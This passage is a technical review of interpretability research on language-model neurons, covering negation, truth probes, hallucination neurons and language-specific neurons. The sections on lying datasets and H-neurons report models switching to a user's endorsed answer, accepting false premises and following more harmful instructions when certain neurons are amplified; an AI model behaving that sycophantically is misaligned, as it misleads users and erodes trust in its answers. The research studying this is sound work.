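Yoon, Lim and colleagues published much better evidence about individual neurons in October 2026, in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* They asked eight models questions like "What is not the capital of Spain?" after the models had answered the ordinary version correctly. The models repeated their original answer in 37% to 71% of cases, with GPT-5.6 Luna at 52% and Claude Sonnet 5 at about 40%. Some of these answers may come from models treating a strange question as a typo, but models also repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident in it.

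Yoon and colleagues looked for the neurons responsible in Gemma 3-12B, using only cases where the model had successfully changed its answer. They gave each neuron the score

s = (a_negated − a_original) × ∂g/∂a

where a is the neuron's activation at the last token and g is the log-probability of the new answer minus that of the original one. The score estimates how much the neuron's change in activation contributed to the change of answer. From 353,280 neurons in the later layers they took the 256 with the highest average scores. In 1,540 new pairs of questions, they then set these neurons back to the activations they had without the negation, and did the same with five attention heads chosen by how much their attention changed.

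| Components set back | Shift towards the original preference | Same number of random components |
|---|---|---|
| Five attention heads | 21.4% | 2.1% |
| 256 MLP neurons | 24.7% | 0.1% |
| Both | 35.2% | 2.2% |

A shift of 100% would mean that the negation no longer affected the model's preference between the two answers. Resetting the 256 neurons, fewer than one in a thousand of those considered, undid about a quarter of the negation's effect and restored the original answer in 44% of cases. Results were similar in the smaller Gemma 3-4B, with a shift of 22.0% for the chosen neurons and −0.3% for random ones. The effect held on examples that were not used to choose the neurons and was compared with a proper random control, which makes the evidence stronger than in most of the studies of emotion neurons.

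These neurons mainly suppress the original answer. When Yoon and colleagues doubled the neurons' response to the negation, the original answer's log-probability fell by 8.26 on average, which reduces its probability by a factor of nearly 4,000. The alternative answer's log-probability also fell, but only by 1.06, a factor of about three. Among the remaining candidates, the neurons tend to favour the same ones within a category whatever the original answer was, such as "Paris" among capitals, rather than computing "any city except Madrid". Consistent with this, models usually change their answer less often when the negation rules out the favoured candidate.

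The random control also doesn't rule out that some of the 256 neurons may simply promote the original answer and receive less input under negation. One of the five chosen heads cuts its attention to words like "Spain" from 36% to 9% under negation, so neurons that depend on that information will be less active. The researchers put back activations from a prompt whose answer is "Madrid", which restores whatever the neurons ordinarily contribute to that answer. Random neurons don't test for this effect because most of them contribute nothing to the answer with or without negation. A fairer control would use the neurons that matter most to the original answer when there is no negation.

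Yoon and colleagues also found that adding "not" shifts the residual stream at the last token in much the same direction for every question. When they subtracted the average shift at layer 24 of Gemma 3-12B, the original answer came back in 57% of 612 pairs. They then gave the selected heads and neurons the activations they normally have under negation, and the figure dropped to 17%, about 39 points lower than when they did the same with random components. Much of the shift's effect in this model therefore passes through the selected components, though the test does not separate neurons from heads. In Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, the difference from random was only 7 to 8 points, mostly because subtracting the shift had restored fewer answers.

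When the researchers ranked neurons separately for each type of question, only about a fifth of the top 256 for a given type were also among the 256 on the general list, so the general list is not a universal negation module.

Suppression dominates here, while Zhou and colleagues found mostly construction, perhaps because the two studies used different test questions. "Not a gas" leaves solids and liquids, an obvious remainder that a model can represent, but "not the capital of Spain" leaves every other city in the world. The two studies agree more on how "not" affects the last token. In Gemma 3-12B too, it acts mainly through other words. It influences words such as "the capital of" in layers 8 to 11, and those words influence the last token in layers 22 to 25. The direct path from "not" to the last token has almost no effect.

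Zhou and colleagues attribute the errors to late attention heads that promote the wrong answer, while Yoon and colleagues find that the correction is present but too weak. When Gemma 3-12B had repeated its answer, doubling the neurons' response changed the answer in 41% of cases. The two explanations could both be true, since late heads that strongly promote the wrong answer would more easily override a weak correction.

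The later MLPs clearly help change the answer. But both studies looked at MLP activity only at the last token, after the negation had reached it, and neither observed an MLP combining "not" with the word it negates. The "hesitate" neuron is still the closest thing to a direct observation of that step.

### One feature for "not" in several languages

English puts "not" after "is", French puts "ne" and "pas" around the verb, and Vietnamese and Chinese put "không" and "不" before it. Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, asked whether multilingual models represent these forms in the same way. In each language, they wrote 350 pairs of short sentences that differ only in negation. They then added or subtracted a vector at the source sentence's tokens while the models translated it. They counted an attempt as successful if the translation gained or lost its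 negation, kept the rest of its content and stayed in the right language.

In three of the models, they steered with a single SAE feature, selected using only English sentences. The table shows how often steering added a negation and how often it removed one, in percent.

| Feature | English | Vietnamese | French | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, layer 4 | 96 / 91 | 91 / 96 | 97 / 95 | 95 / 95 |
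| Qwen3.5-9B, layer 10 | 97 / 95 | 93 / 94 | 99 / 97 | 96 / 98 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 13 | 84 / 91 | 72 / 57 | 87 / 92 | 90 / 82 |

The Gemma and Qwen features worked nearly as well in Russian, Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian. Nguyen and colleagues also steered all six of their models with the average difference between negated and affirmative sentences. As a control, they tried random vectors of the same length, which typically added no negations and removed at most 8%. This is strong evidence that the models use a shared representation of negation across languages.

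Gemma's feature fires on the negation word itself, Llama's on other words in the negated context, and Qwen's on both. Gemma's feature is also in the earliest of the three layers, so the difference may reflect the same movement of "not" to its neighbours that Zhou and colleagues traced. This is only a guess, because the comparison uses one feature from each of three different models.

All three autoencoders take the residual stream as input, rather than the output of an MLP, so the features may not come from MLPs. A feature that fires on "not" and "không" needs no context, so it could depend on little more than recognising the words. It would then correspond to N in the toy example.

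Translation also requires less of a model than answering a question does, because a model can translate "He is not happy" by reproducing the negation, without working out what "not happy" implies. The most interesting cases are therefore 44 negated Chinese sentences that the models had translated without a separate negation word, for instance with "unwilling". Subtracting the negation vector reversed the meaning of 68% of these translations, for example changing "We are unwilling to participate" to "We want to participate". In those cases the vector affected the choice of word, which means that some later part of the model combines the negation with the verb. The experiment does not show whether that part is an MLP.

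## Truthfulness

The sentence "Paris is not in France" is false, but its words fit together well, and a model that judged statements by that fit would accept it. Research on truthfulness keeps running into this problem, partly because "truthfulness" can mean at least four things:

- The statement is true, so it matches the world.
- The model treats the statement as true, rightly or wrongly.
- The text is of a kind that is usually true, such as a familiar pairing of words or an encyclopedia's style.
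- The model is honest, so it says what it treats as true.

All four agree on "Paris is in France", so it is a poor test of any of them. Researchers usually label their examples by whether they are factually true, because that is easy to look up. But they mostly want to know what the model treats as true, or whether it is being honest.

### Truth directions and negated statements

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, studied Llama 2 models with simple statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan". To find where a model represents whether a statement is true, they prompted it to label "The city of Chicago is in Canada" as TRUE or FALSE, and patched in residual-stream vectors from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". Patching changed the answer at the city's name, at the statement's last word and full stop, and at the end of the prompt. The vectors at the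 end of the statement resemble those at the commas that carried sentiment in Pythia.

The vectors for true and false statements formed separate groups at the full stop, even when the prompt did not ask about truth. The difference between the two group means gave a truth direction, and moving the vectors along such a direction made the model treat false statements as true. Because the patching and steering change the model's verdict but not the facts, both concern what the model treats as true.

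The direction might still represent how likely the text is rather than whether it is true. For statements about cities, truth correlates at 0.85 with the probability that Llama 2 70B assigns to the text. For the negated versions, the correlation is −0.63, because "France" is the most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in". A probe for likely text should therefore tend to mislabel negated statements. Levinstein and Herrmann showed that an early truth probe by Azaria and Mitchell did fail on statements with "not".

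Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) proposed a repair with two directions. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector for a statement is then roughly

x ≈ μ + τ t_G + τp t_P

where μ is an average, t_G is a general truth direction, and t_P is a direction whose meaning flips under negation. A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns a mixture of t_G and t_P, and the t_P part has the wrong sign on negated ones. Training on both kinds of statement lets the probe isolate t_G.

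The product τp is +1 for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", so it tracks whether the two names go together, regardless of what the sentence asserts. To compute truth from τp, the model has to multiply it by p, the same nonlinear step needed to get the sentiment of "not terrible" from that of "terrible".

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) tracked this change across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They scored probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one (0.5 is guessing). A probe trained on affirmative city statements was nearly perfect from layer 4. But in layers 4 to 10 its AUROC on the negated versions was close to 0, meaning it almost always ranked false statements above true ones. At layer 7 the flipping direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variance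 and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33%, and by the middle layers the general direction explained more than the flipping direction.

The two-direction fix therefore seems to describe a model partway through computing whether a sentence is true. Poulis and colleagues probed only the residual stream, so we don't know whether MLPs perform this computation.

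### Other kinds of truth, and lying

Truth probes can fail on datasets they weren't trained on, as well as on negation. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) tested probes trained only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On new TruthfulQA questions, the probes beat the model's own judgement of its answers by nearly 20 points, but on eight other datasets they did about 10 points worse than it.

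*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reports that superficial rewording also lowers probe scores. The scores dropped as the wording became less like what the model had probably seen in training, even for questions the model answered correctly. Larger models were no more robust. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) still describes transfer between datasets as a challenge.

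In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) report more favourable results, at least for plain statements. They trained probes in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on five types of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one type worked well on the other four. But the same probes scored only about 0.55 on two new datasets about lying.

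One of those datasets covers sycophancy. The model answers a science question, then answers it again after a user who claims expertise endorses a different option. If the model switches to the user's answer, the researchers count that as a lie. But an expert's opinion on their own subject is some evidence, so the model may have come to treat the new answer as true. In that case, a truth probe should not flag the answer as a lie.

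In the other dataset, the prompt asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so a true statement goes against the request and is labeled a lie. A probe that detects factual truth should therefore score near 0, and a probe that detects whether the model is doing what the user expects should score near 1. The score of 0.55 is not close to either value.

A single probe trained on all the datasets did well on all of them, so Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists alongside more specialised ones. However, steering along the general direction slightly worsened the model's answers, while steering along specialised directions improved them, so there is little sign that the model uses the general direction.

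### How a truth direction could arise without an MLP

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a network trained to predict text might represent truth because false statements tend to occur near other false statements. In a text that calls the moon landing a hoax, for example, a model predicts better if it gives more weight to "flat" as the shape of the Earth.

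Their evidence for this clustering comes from news articles in which annotators had marked events as certainly true or certainly false. Two events from the same article were both certainly false about twice as often as chance would predict. But the annotators were marking whether the article presents an event as having happened. The event in "The strike did not take place" would be marked certainly false even if the sentence is true, so the figures provide little evidence about false claims.

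The theory itself does not depend on those articles. In their artificial data, each text has two subjects with one attribute each, such as "France Paris Italy Rome". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. If there are many possible attributes, knowing which case applies saves

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1−ρ) log₂ (1−ρ)

bits when the model predicts the second attribute. That is a full bit if half the texts are false, and about 0.08 bits if 1% are.

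The simplest model that learned to do this has one attention layer, a normalisation step and no MLP. Roughly speaking, attention adds "Paris" and subtracts "France" when the input is "France", and does the reverse when the input is "Paris". For a true pair such as "France Paris", these terms cancel. For a false pair such as "France Rome", the sum is Paris − France + Italy − Rome, where nothing cancels, so the resulting vector is longer.

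A linear probe can't use length alone, because these long vectors point in many different directions. The normalisation step solves this by rescaling every vector to the same length. Suppose each of the four terms has length 1, and every vector also has a shared component of length 1. For a true pair, only the shared component is left, and it stays at 1. For a false pair, the total length is √5, so normalisation shrinks the shared component to 1/√5, or about 0.45. A threshold on that component then separates true from false. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that in this model no linear separation exists without normalisation.

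In a version with all weights trained and ρ at 0.99, the network memorised the pairs within 1,000 training batches, but truth became readable only after about 7,500. Small transformers with MLPs, trained on natural-language sentences, also memorised first and truth became readable later, but the experiments did not isolate the MLPs' contribution. In Llama 3 8B, the correct answer in a factual sentence was about 4.6 times less likely after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding a truth vector at layer 11 tended to make the correct answer more likely again.

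The nonlinear step in this account comes from normalisation, so a truth direction is not by itself evidence that an MLP helped compute it. MLPs in a large model may help to recall "Paris", but that is a separate dispute. The theory also applies mainly to kinds of text that are usually true. In the artificial data, "true" means the attribute that most often follows the subject, and the direction is useful because it helps the model predict what sort of text comes next.

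### Neurons that vote on answers

Direct evidence about MLPs has to come from their neurons. *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* describes TruthV, a method that needs 30 labelled multiple-choice questions for each dataset. It appends each candidate answer to the question and records every MLP neuron's activation at the last token. It then scores each neuron by how often its activation is highest for the correct answer, and keeps the top 0.1%. On a new question, each of these neurons votes for the answer that activates it most. Choosing neurons whose activation is lowest for the correct answer works about as well, which makes sense in gated MLPs, where activations can be negative.

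The table gives average percent accuracy over ten datasets. One baseline picks the answer that the model assigns the highest probability. The other, NoVo, uses the same 30 examples to choose attention heads, which vote by the size of their outputs.

| Model | Most probable answer | Attention heads (NoVo) | MLP neurons (TruthV) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 41.7 | 57.8 | 66.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B-it | 49.3 | 61.7 | 70.3 |
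| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 46.6 | 52.3 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 41.0 | 63.3 | 70.3 |

The neurons clearly carry information about which answer is correct, but they don't show that MLPs carry more of it than attention, because a model has hundreds of thousands of neurons to choose from and far fewer attention heads. With so many neurons, some will also score well by chance. In a model with 240,000 neurons, about 170 would get at least 24 out of 30 two-choice questions right this way. When the neurons were selected using the full training set instead of 30 examples, Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on QASC's science questions rose from 50.1% to 71.6%, so the 30-example selection had evidently missed many of the better neurons.

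It is unclear whether the neurons respond to truth or only to plausibility. In several of the ten datasets, including SWAG and HellaSwag, the task is to choose the most sensible continuation of a passage, so the correct answer is the plausible one by design. CommonsenseQA 2.0, which has yes-or-no questions, is closer to a test of truth. TruthV scored between 53.7% and 60.6% on it, where guessing gives 50%, and choosing the model's most probable answer did better in three of the four models.

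The neurons transfer between datasets. In Gemma-2-2B, neurons chosen on SWAG scored 71.9% on QASC, compared with 74.7% for neurons chosen on QASC itself and 12.5% for guessing. SWAG asks for sensible sentence endings and QASC asks science questions, so neurons that work on both may well be measuring how well an answer fits its question.

These neurons' activations are also informative only when compared between answers to the same question. On PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks, the best neuron usually had a higher activation for the correct answer than for the incorrect one. Across questions, however, its activations for true and false answers overlapped heavily, so no fixed threshold would reliably separate them. The logit lens didn't connect the best neurons with words about truth. TruthV only reads activations, so it doesn't show whether the model uses these neurons.

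### "Truth neurons" and the choice between A and B

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Truth Neurons*, did switch neurons off. They gave six models TruthfulQA questions with one true and one false answer, labelled A and B in random order. For each neuron they estimated its contribution to the probability P of an answer as

Attr(P) = (a − a₀) × (average of ∂P/∂a as the activation moves from a₀ to a)

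where a is the neuron's activation and a₀ its value on a baseline input. They kept neurons that contributed more to the correct letter than to the wrong one, consistently across questions. The search covered attention modules as well as MLPs, so the results are not about MLPs alone. In Llama-3.1-8B it found 37 neurons, fewer than one in 10,000.

The table shows accuracy in percent before and after setting these neurons to zero. TruthfulQA and TriviaQA have two options per question, so guessing gives 50%. MMLU, a broad knowledge test, has four options.

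| Model | Neurons | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35 | 65.7 → 58.6 | 63.5 → 62.9 | 62.1 → 62.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 114 | 55.6 → 49.9 | 58.6 → 55.2 | 51.9 → 44.5 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 655 | 50.8 → 49.4 | 60.1 → 59.5 | 50.8 → 28.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37 | 62.2 → 43.3 | 70.2 → 62.4 | 61.3 → 53.9 |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 181 | 58.1 → 50.0 | 63.4 → 52.1 | 45.2 → 44.7 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 75 | 61.9 → 49.4 | 59.1 → 49.9 | 58.7 → 55.7 |

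Switching off the same number of random neurons changed TruthfulQA accuracy by less than one point in every model, so in most of the models the chosen neurons matter for answering. OLMo-2-7B is an exception on TruthfulQA because its accuracy was near chance before any neurons were switched off and had little room to fall.

Li and colleagues conclude that the neurons encode truthfulness in general, but their selection method allows a more mundane explanation. They used only questions that the model answered correctly, so the correct option was also the one the model preferred. A neuron could therefore score highly without representing truth, either by strengthening whichever option the model already prefers or by helping the model convert its choice into the right letter. OLMo-2-7B's results fit this explanation well. Its MMLU score fell almost to the 25% expected from guessing, while its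 TriviaQA score hardly changed, which would be surprising if the neurons represented truth. At best the experiment measures what the model treats as true, and it may only measure how the model answers multiple-choice questions.

### Hallucination neurons

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for neurons that predict hallucination, meaning a confident answer that is false. They asked each model TriviaQA questions ten times and kept 1,000 questions with ten correct answers and 1,000 with ten wrong ones. For each MLP neuron they computed

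c_j = ‖a_j v_j‖ / ‖m‖

which is the size of the neuron's output relative to the output m of its whole sublayer, averaged over the words that gave the answer. They then trained a linear classifier with an L1 penalty, which pushes most weights to exactly zero. The neurons left with positive weights are the "H-neurons", between one in 100,000 and one in 3,000 of the total.

In six models, classifiers using these neurons recognised wrong TriviaQA answers with 70% to 84% accuracy, compared with 56% to 68% for classifiers using the same number of random neurons. They were also 66% to 76% accurate on biomedical questions. On questions about invented things, such as a medicine that doesn't exist, the classifiers for five models scored between 72% and 97%. The one for Llama-3.1-8B scored 43%, lower than the classifier using random neurons from the same model.

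Unlike TruthV, the study never compares a true and a false answer to the same question. Questions that a model gets wrong ten times out of ten are probably about more obscure things than questions it always gets right. The neurons could therefore be responding to an unfamiliar name or to the model's uncertainty, rather than to the answer being false. The measure c_j also ignores the direction in which a neuron writes, so it doesn't show what the neuron contributes.

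When Gao and colleagues multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3, the models generally became more compliant as the factor rose. They accepted more false premises and misleading passages, gave in more often when a user disputed a correct answer, and followed more harmful instructions. The average slopes correspond to an increase of roughly 7 to 9 percentage points over the whole range. These tests measure something closer to honesty than to truth, and the researchers interpret the neurons as reflecting a tendency to go along with the user.

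Two later studies tested how specific the neurons are. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) trained classifiers in six domains and five models. The average AUROC was 0.783 when a classifier was tested in its training domain and 0.563 in a different one. This is a harsh test of the original claim, because the domains include judging the sentiment of financial news and finding vulnerable code, where a "hallucination" is just a wrong classification. Still, a general signal for false answers should have scored higher than 0.563 across domains.

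Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, stayed closer to the original by using question-answering datasets and two 4-billion-parameter Gemma models. Detection worked again, with an AUROC of 0.81 on TriviaQA from nine neurons. But 19 of the 22 neurons they examined in Gemma 3 4B correlated above 0.7 with neurons that the classifier had not selected. When several neurons carry the same signal, an L1 penalty tends to keep one of them somewhat arbitrarily. No neuron was selected on all three datasets, although classifiers trained on one dataset still worked to some extent on the others. The signal is apparently spread over many neurons, and the classifier selects only a sample of them.

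When Cavus and colleagues switched off the nine neurons, Gemma's accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 49.6% to 47.2%, whereas removing a cause of false answers should have raised it. Switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered accuracy to 48.2%, which accounts for more than half of the drop. The researchers kept neurons with negative weights as well as positive ones, so some of the nine may have supported correct answers. Either way, the difference of about one point between the nine neurons and the random ones is too small to show that the nine cause hallucination.

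### The dead salmon

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it pictures of people, and found "active" brain regions with the standard statistics of the time. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that common methods for studying neural networks can do the same with networks whose weights are random. Its proposed test is to run the whole analysis again on B randomised copies of the network. If r of them score at least as high as the real one, then

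p = (1 + r) / (B + 1)

estimates how easily such a score arises without any training.

One experiment used probes to detect the sentiment of film reviews in BERT and in 100 randomised copies of it. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but no layer's results were statistically distinguishable from those of the random copies. This can happen because a random network still gives different words different vectors, so a probe can memorise which words are negative.

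Statements about cities should be fairly free of surface cues to their truth. If each city and each country appears equally often in true and false statements, no single word indicates whether a statement is true, and the network has to combine the two names. Datasets with written-out wrong answers are more likely to contain such cues, because false answers may differ from true ones in length or style. For example, GPT-4.1 wrote the false TriviaQA answers for Li and colleagues.

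ChatGPT wrote the false answers in the HaluEval benchmark, and the neurons TruthV selected may have picked up its style. In Llama-3.2-3B, these neurons identified false answers to questions with 93.9% accuracy. That was the best result of the four models, although Llama-3.2-3B had the lowest average on the other ten datasets. A small model is unlikely to be so much better at recognising falsehood on just one dataset. The other two neuron studies used random neurons from the trained model as a control, but that would not settle this question, because random neurons have not gone through the selection from several hundred thousand that finds such cues. Running the same selection on a randomised copy of the network would show how much of the 93.9% comes from the wording alone.

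## The language of a text

A passage's language is much easier to determine than its truth. The language also stays the same throughout the passage, whereas sentiment can change between sentences and a "not" may affect only the next word. Knowing the language helps a model predict almost every token, since French text usually continues in French. If MLP neurons represent any general feature cleanly, language should be one such feature.

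As with sentiment, though, a probe might detect it from single words even in a network with random weights.

### One neuron for French

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, searched for such neurons with sparse probing. An ordinary probe can combine all the neurons in a layer. A sparse probe is a linear classifier with at most k nonzero weights, so its prediction depends only on

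w_1 a_1 + … + w_k a_k + b

where a_1 to a_k are the activations of the chosen neurons. With k = 1, the probe is a threshold on one neuron. The researchers first kept the neurons whose average activation differed most between the two classes. They then either solved for the best small set exactly or repeatedly retrained the probe on the neurons with the largest weights.

They applied this to seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using multilingual text from the European Parliament. For each passage they averaged every neuron's activation over all tokens. They scored the probes by

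F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P (precision) is the share of passages classified as French that really are French, and R (recall) is the share of French passages that the probe finds. Because of the averaging, a neuron that fires only on French nouns could also score well. Gurnee and colleagues therefore recorded the best neurons' activations at every token, and found some that fire on French text and almost nowhere else.

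In the smallest model, setting a single neuron to zero raised the loss (the average prediction error) on French passages by 8% and hardly changed it for other languages. The largest model has about 44 times as many neurons, and the increase was 40 times smaller, at 0.2%. Perhaps more neurons contribute to predicting French text in the largest model, or others compensate when one is missing.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a model dedicates a whole neuron to a feature like "French" because interference would be harmful. Many word combinations can share neurons in the early layers because only one of them occurs at a time, whereas "French" stays active throughout a passage, alongside many other features.

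To recognise a language from context, a model needs information from other tokens. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) shows one way it can get this information. Some attention heads in GPT-2 small attend broadly, mostly regardless of content, so their combined output is roughly a linear summary of the surrounding text. Neurons in the first layer take that summary as input, and one of them distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. In such a scheme, each word contributes separately to the neuron's input. "Colour" might raise the input and "color" might lower it. The MLP is needed only for the final threshold, which makes the neuron fire if the total is high enough.

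### German word endings

*Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues, 2023) examines how the smallest Pythia model uses a neuron for German. Neuron 669 in layer 3 separates German from English with an F1 of 0.97. When the researchers fixed it at its average activation on English text, the loss on German text rose by more than 10%.

They then split this damage into direct and indirect effects. They measured the direct effect by ablating the neuron but giving all later components their normal activations, which removed only the neuron's own contribution to the output. They measured the indirect effect by leaving the neuron alone and giving the later components the activations from the ablated run. Both effects were large. The neuron directly promotes frequent German tokens, with almost no effect on frequent English ones, and it indirectly affects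 the output by changing what neurons in later layers do.

A made-up example shows why later neurons need to know the language. Suppose the last two tokens are "Inform" and "ation". In English the word may be complete, or "s" may follow, but in German the plural ending is "en". Let W be 1 after these two tokens and 0 otherwise, and let G be 1 in German text and 0 otherwise. A later neuron with the activation

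ReLU(G + W − 1.5)

fires only if both are 1, and its output vector can then promote "en". This is the same kind of calculation as the one for "not terrible", with the language in place of the negation.

Quirke and colleagues looked for real cases among German trigrams, sequences of three tokens in which the model has to predict the third. They selected 189 that depended heavily on the German neuron's effect through later layers, and tested them after random strings of common German tokens. Ablating the neuron more than doubled the loss on these trigrams, almost entirely through later layers. A large effect was expected because they had selected for it. They also note that the trigrams do not correspond to single neurons, so several neurons must share the calculation in the example.

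The ablation alone does not show whether later neurons combine language with the preceding letters or respond to German in general and promote common endings whatever came before. The training history makes a combination more likely. The model learned the trigrams early, around the tenth saved checkpoint, when ablating the German neuron made almost no difference to them, and only gradually came to depend on the neuron. The ability to recognise the letters must therefore have existed separately.

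Oddly, predictions of these trigrams hardly improved as the dependence grew. The researchers speculate that requiring German text stops the trigram detectors from firing by mistake on other text, which might improve predictions there.

The same training run shows that a good probe score can mean little. At some point in the run, 229 neurons, about 2% of all neurons in the model, reached an F1 of at least 0.85 for German. Most soon stopped detecting German this well, and ablating most of them had no noticeable effect on the loss.

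### Finding language neurons in larger models

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, searched whole models of up to 70 billion parameters, without training any probes. They ran each model on Wikipedia text, with 100 million tokens per language, and recorded the share of tokens p_k on which a neuron was active in language k. Their score, language activation probability entropy (LAPE), is the entropy that later studies used to look for emotion neurons, computed over languages instead of emotions:

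LAPE = −Σ q_k log q_k, with q_k = p_k / (p_1 + … + p_l)

where l is the number of languages. The researchers kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores. They also required a neuron to be active on a large share of tokens in at least one language (more than 51.5% in LLaMA-2 70B), which excludes neurons that are nearly always silent.

A neuron with a low score can respond to more than one language. With seven languages, a neuron active on 60% of French tokens and 5% of tokens in each other language scores 1.23 (using natural logarithms). A neuron active on 60% of both French and Spanish tokens, and on none in the other five languages, scores 0.69 and so counts as more specific. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) also points out that the method accepts neurons shared between languages. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared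 in Code Language Models* (2025) warns that the results depend heavily on the chosen thresholds.

The method was set to select 1% of neurons, which in LLaMA-2 70B is about 23,000 of 2.29 million. English had only 836 of these, while the six other languages had between 4,980 and 6,154 each. Tang and colleagues suggest that the model needs fewer dedicated neurons for its dominant language. Alternatively, the neurons it uses for English may also fire in other languages, in which case the entropy score would exclude them.

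They then zeroed the neurons for one language at a time and had GPT-4 grade the model's answers from 1 to 10. The table's last column gives the lowest score that resulted from zeroing any other language's neurons.

| Language of the question | Normal | Random neurons off | Own neurons off | Most harmful other language off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 4.30 | 4.18 | 2.46 | 3.21 (Japanese) |
| French | 4.19 | 4.22 | 2.50 | 2.57 (Spanish) |
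| Spanish | 3.51 | 3.35 | 2.01 | 2.29 (French) |
| Vietnamese | 3.70 | 3.53 | 2.74 | 3.01 (French) |
| Indonesian | 4.16 | 4.42 | 2.84 | 3.34 (Spanish) |
| Japanese | 2.86 | 2.99 | 1.84 | 2.31 (Chinese) |

Removing a language's own neurons always hurt that language the most, and removing random neurons had little effect. But removing the Spanish neurons hurt French almost as much as removing the French ones, so "French neuron" is too narrow a name for some of them. Chinese and Japanese shared about a quarter of their neurons.

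Switching neurons on also changed the output language. LLaMA-2 often answers questions in the wrong language, so the researchers raised the activations of the right language's neurons to their usual level. The share of Indonesian questions answered in Indonesian rose from 40% to 99%, and the share for Vietnamese rose from 60% to 97%. Quality scores mostly rose too, although the Vietnamese score fell slightly. In one example, with Spanish neurons switched off and Chinese neurons switched on, the model answered a Spanish question in Chinese, except for the first word, "Time".

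*Language Arithmetics* (2025) reports similar control over Llama-3.1-8B. When it suppressed the main language, the model fell back on the next most probable one.

Later selection methods address some weaknesses of LAPE. Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, object that a neuron can be more active in one language without affecting how well the model handles that language, so they select neurons by the effect of intervening on them. Masking the neurons they selected for one language mostly left performance in other languages intact. LAPE also treats negative activations as inactivity. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) instead compares the full range of activations between languages. Intervening on the neurons it selected did up to 4.9 times as much damage to the target language, per neuron, as intervening on LAPE's.

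### Shared middle layers

Most of the language neurons in LLaMA-2 70B are near the two ends of the network. The second layer has about 7,000, layers 5 to 47 have only about 100 each, and each of the last four has more than 1,000. Tang and colleagues also compared the model's vectors for translations of the same questions. The vectors quickly became more similar in the early layers, then less similar towards the end, the opposite of the pattern in the neuron counts. The researchers conclude that early layers convert different languages into a shared form and late layers convert the result back into words of a particular language.

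The similarity curve would be more convincing if compared with a curve for unrelated sentences, since vectors in the same layer may be similar even when the sentences differ in meaning. The pattern in the early layers also varies between models. *Language Arithmetics* found language neurons mainly in the deeper layers of newer models, unlike in LLaMA-2 and BLOOM.

Individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B fit the same account. Arora and colleagues traced how the model chooses between verbs such as "has" and "have" in English sentences. One contributing neuron, in layer 17, fires on plural nouns in several languages. Another, in layer 30, activates positively on the English "it" and negatively on various Russian nouns and pronouns. In their circuit for naming state capitals, they describe one neuron for "state" in the first layer as specific to English and another, two layers later, as multilingual.

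Anthropic found similar circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku for the same prompt in three languages, according to Willison (2025). *The Same but Different* compared English and Chinese models and found evidence of the same circuit where the two languages share a grammatical process. The negation features that worked across languages are another example of sharing between languages.

*The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) tried to identify the neurons that perform this conversion. It describes MLP neurons that move a vector from a language's own region of activation space into a shared region, and others that move it back. Most of the neurons that move it back are specific to a language, but most of those that move it into the shared region are not. Related languages can share some of these neurons. A search limited to language-specific neurons would therefore miss much of the conversion.

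The model still has to keep track of which language to write in. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs* (2025) studied this with cross-layer transcoders, whose features can contribute to the outputs of several later MLPs. A small set of features in the final layers linearly decodes the language from information already present in the first layers. The researchers could suppress one language and substitute another by changing these features.

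This would explain how the model can retain the language of a text even though its middle layers have few language-specific neurons, since the residual stream can carry the information past those layers. *How Do Language Models Speak Languages?* found a similar division by examining cases where models switch languages by mistake. Small groups of neurons help maintain the intended language, while a separate process represents the meaning.

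### Why activating Hindi neurons does not teach Hindi

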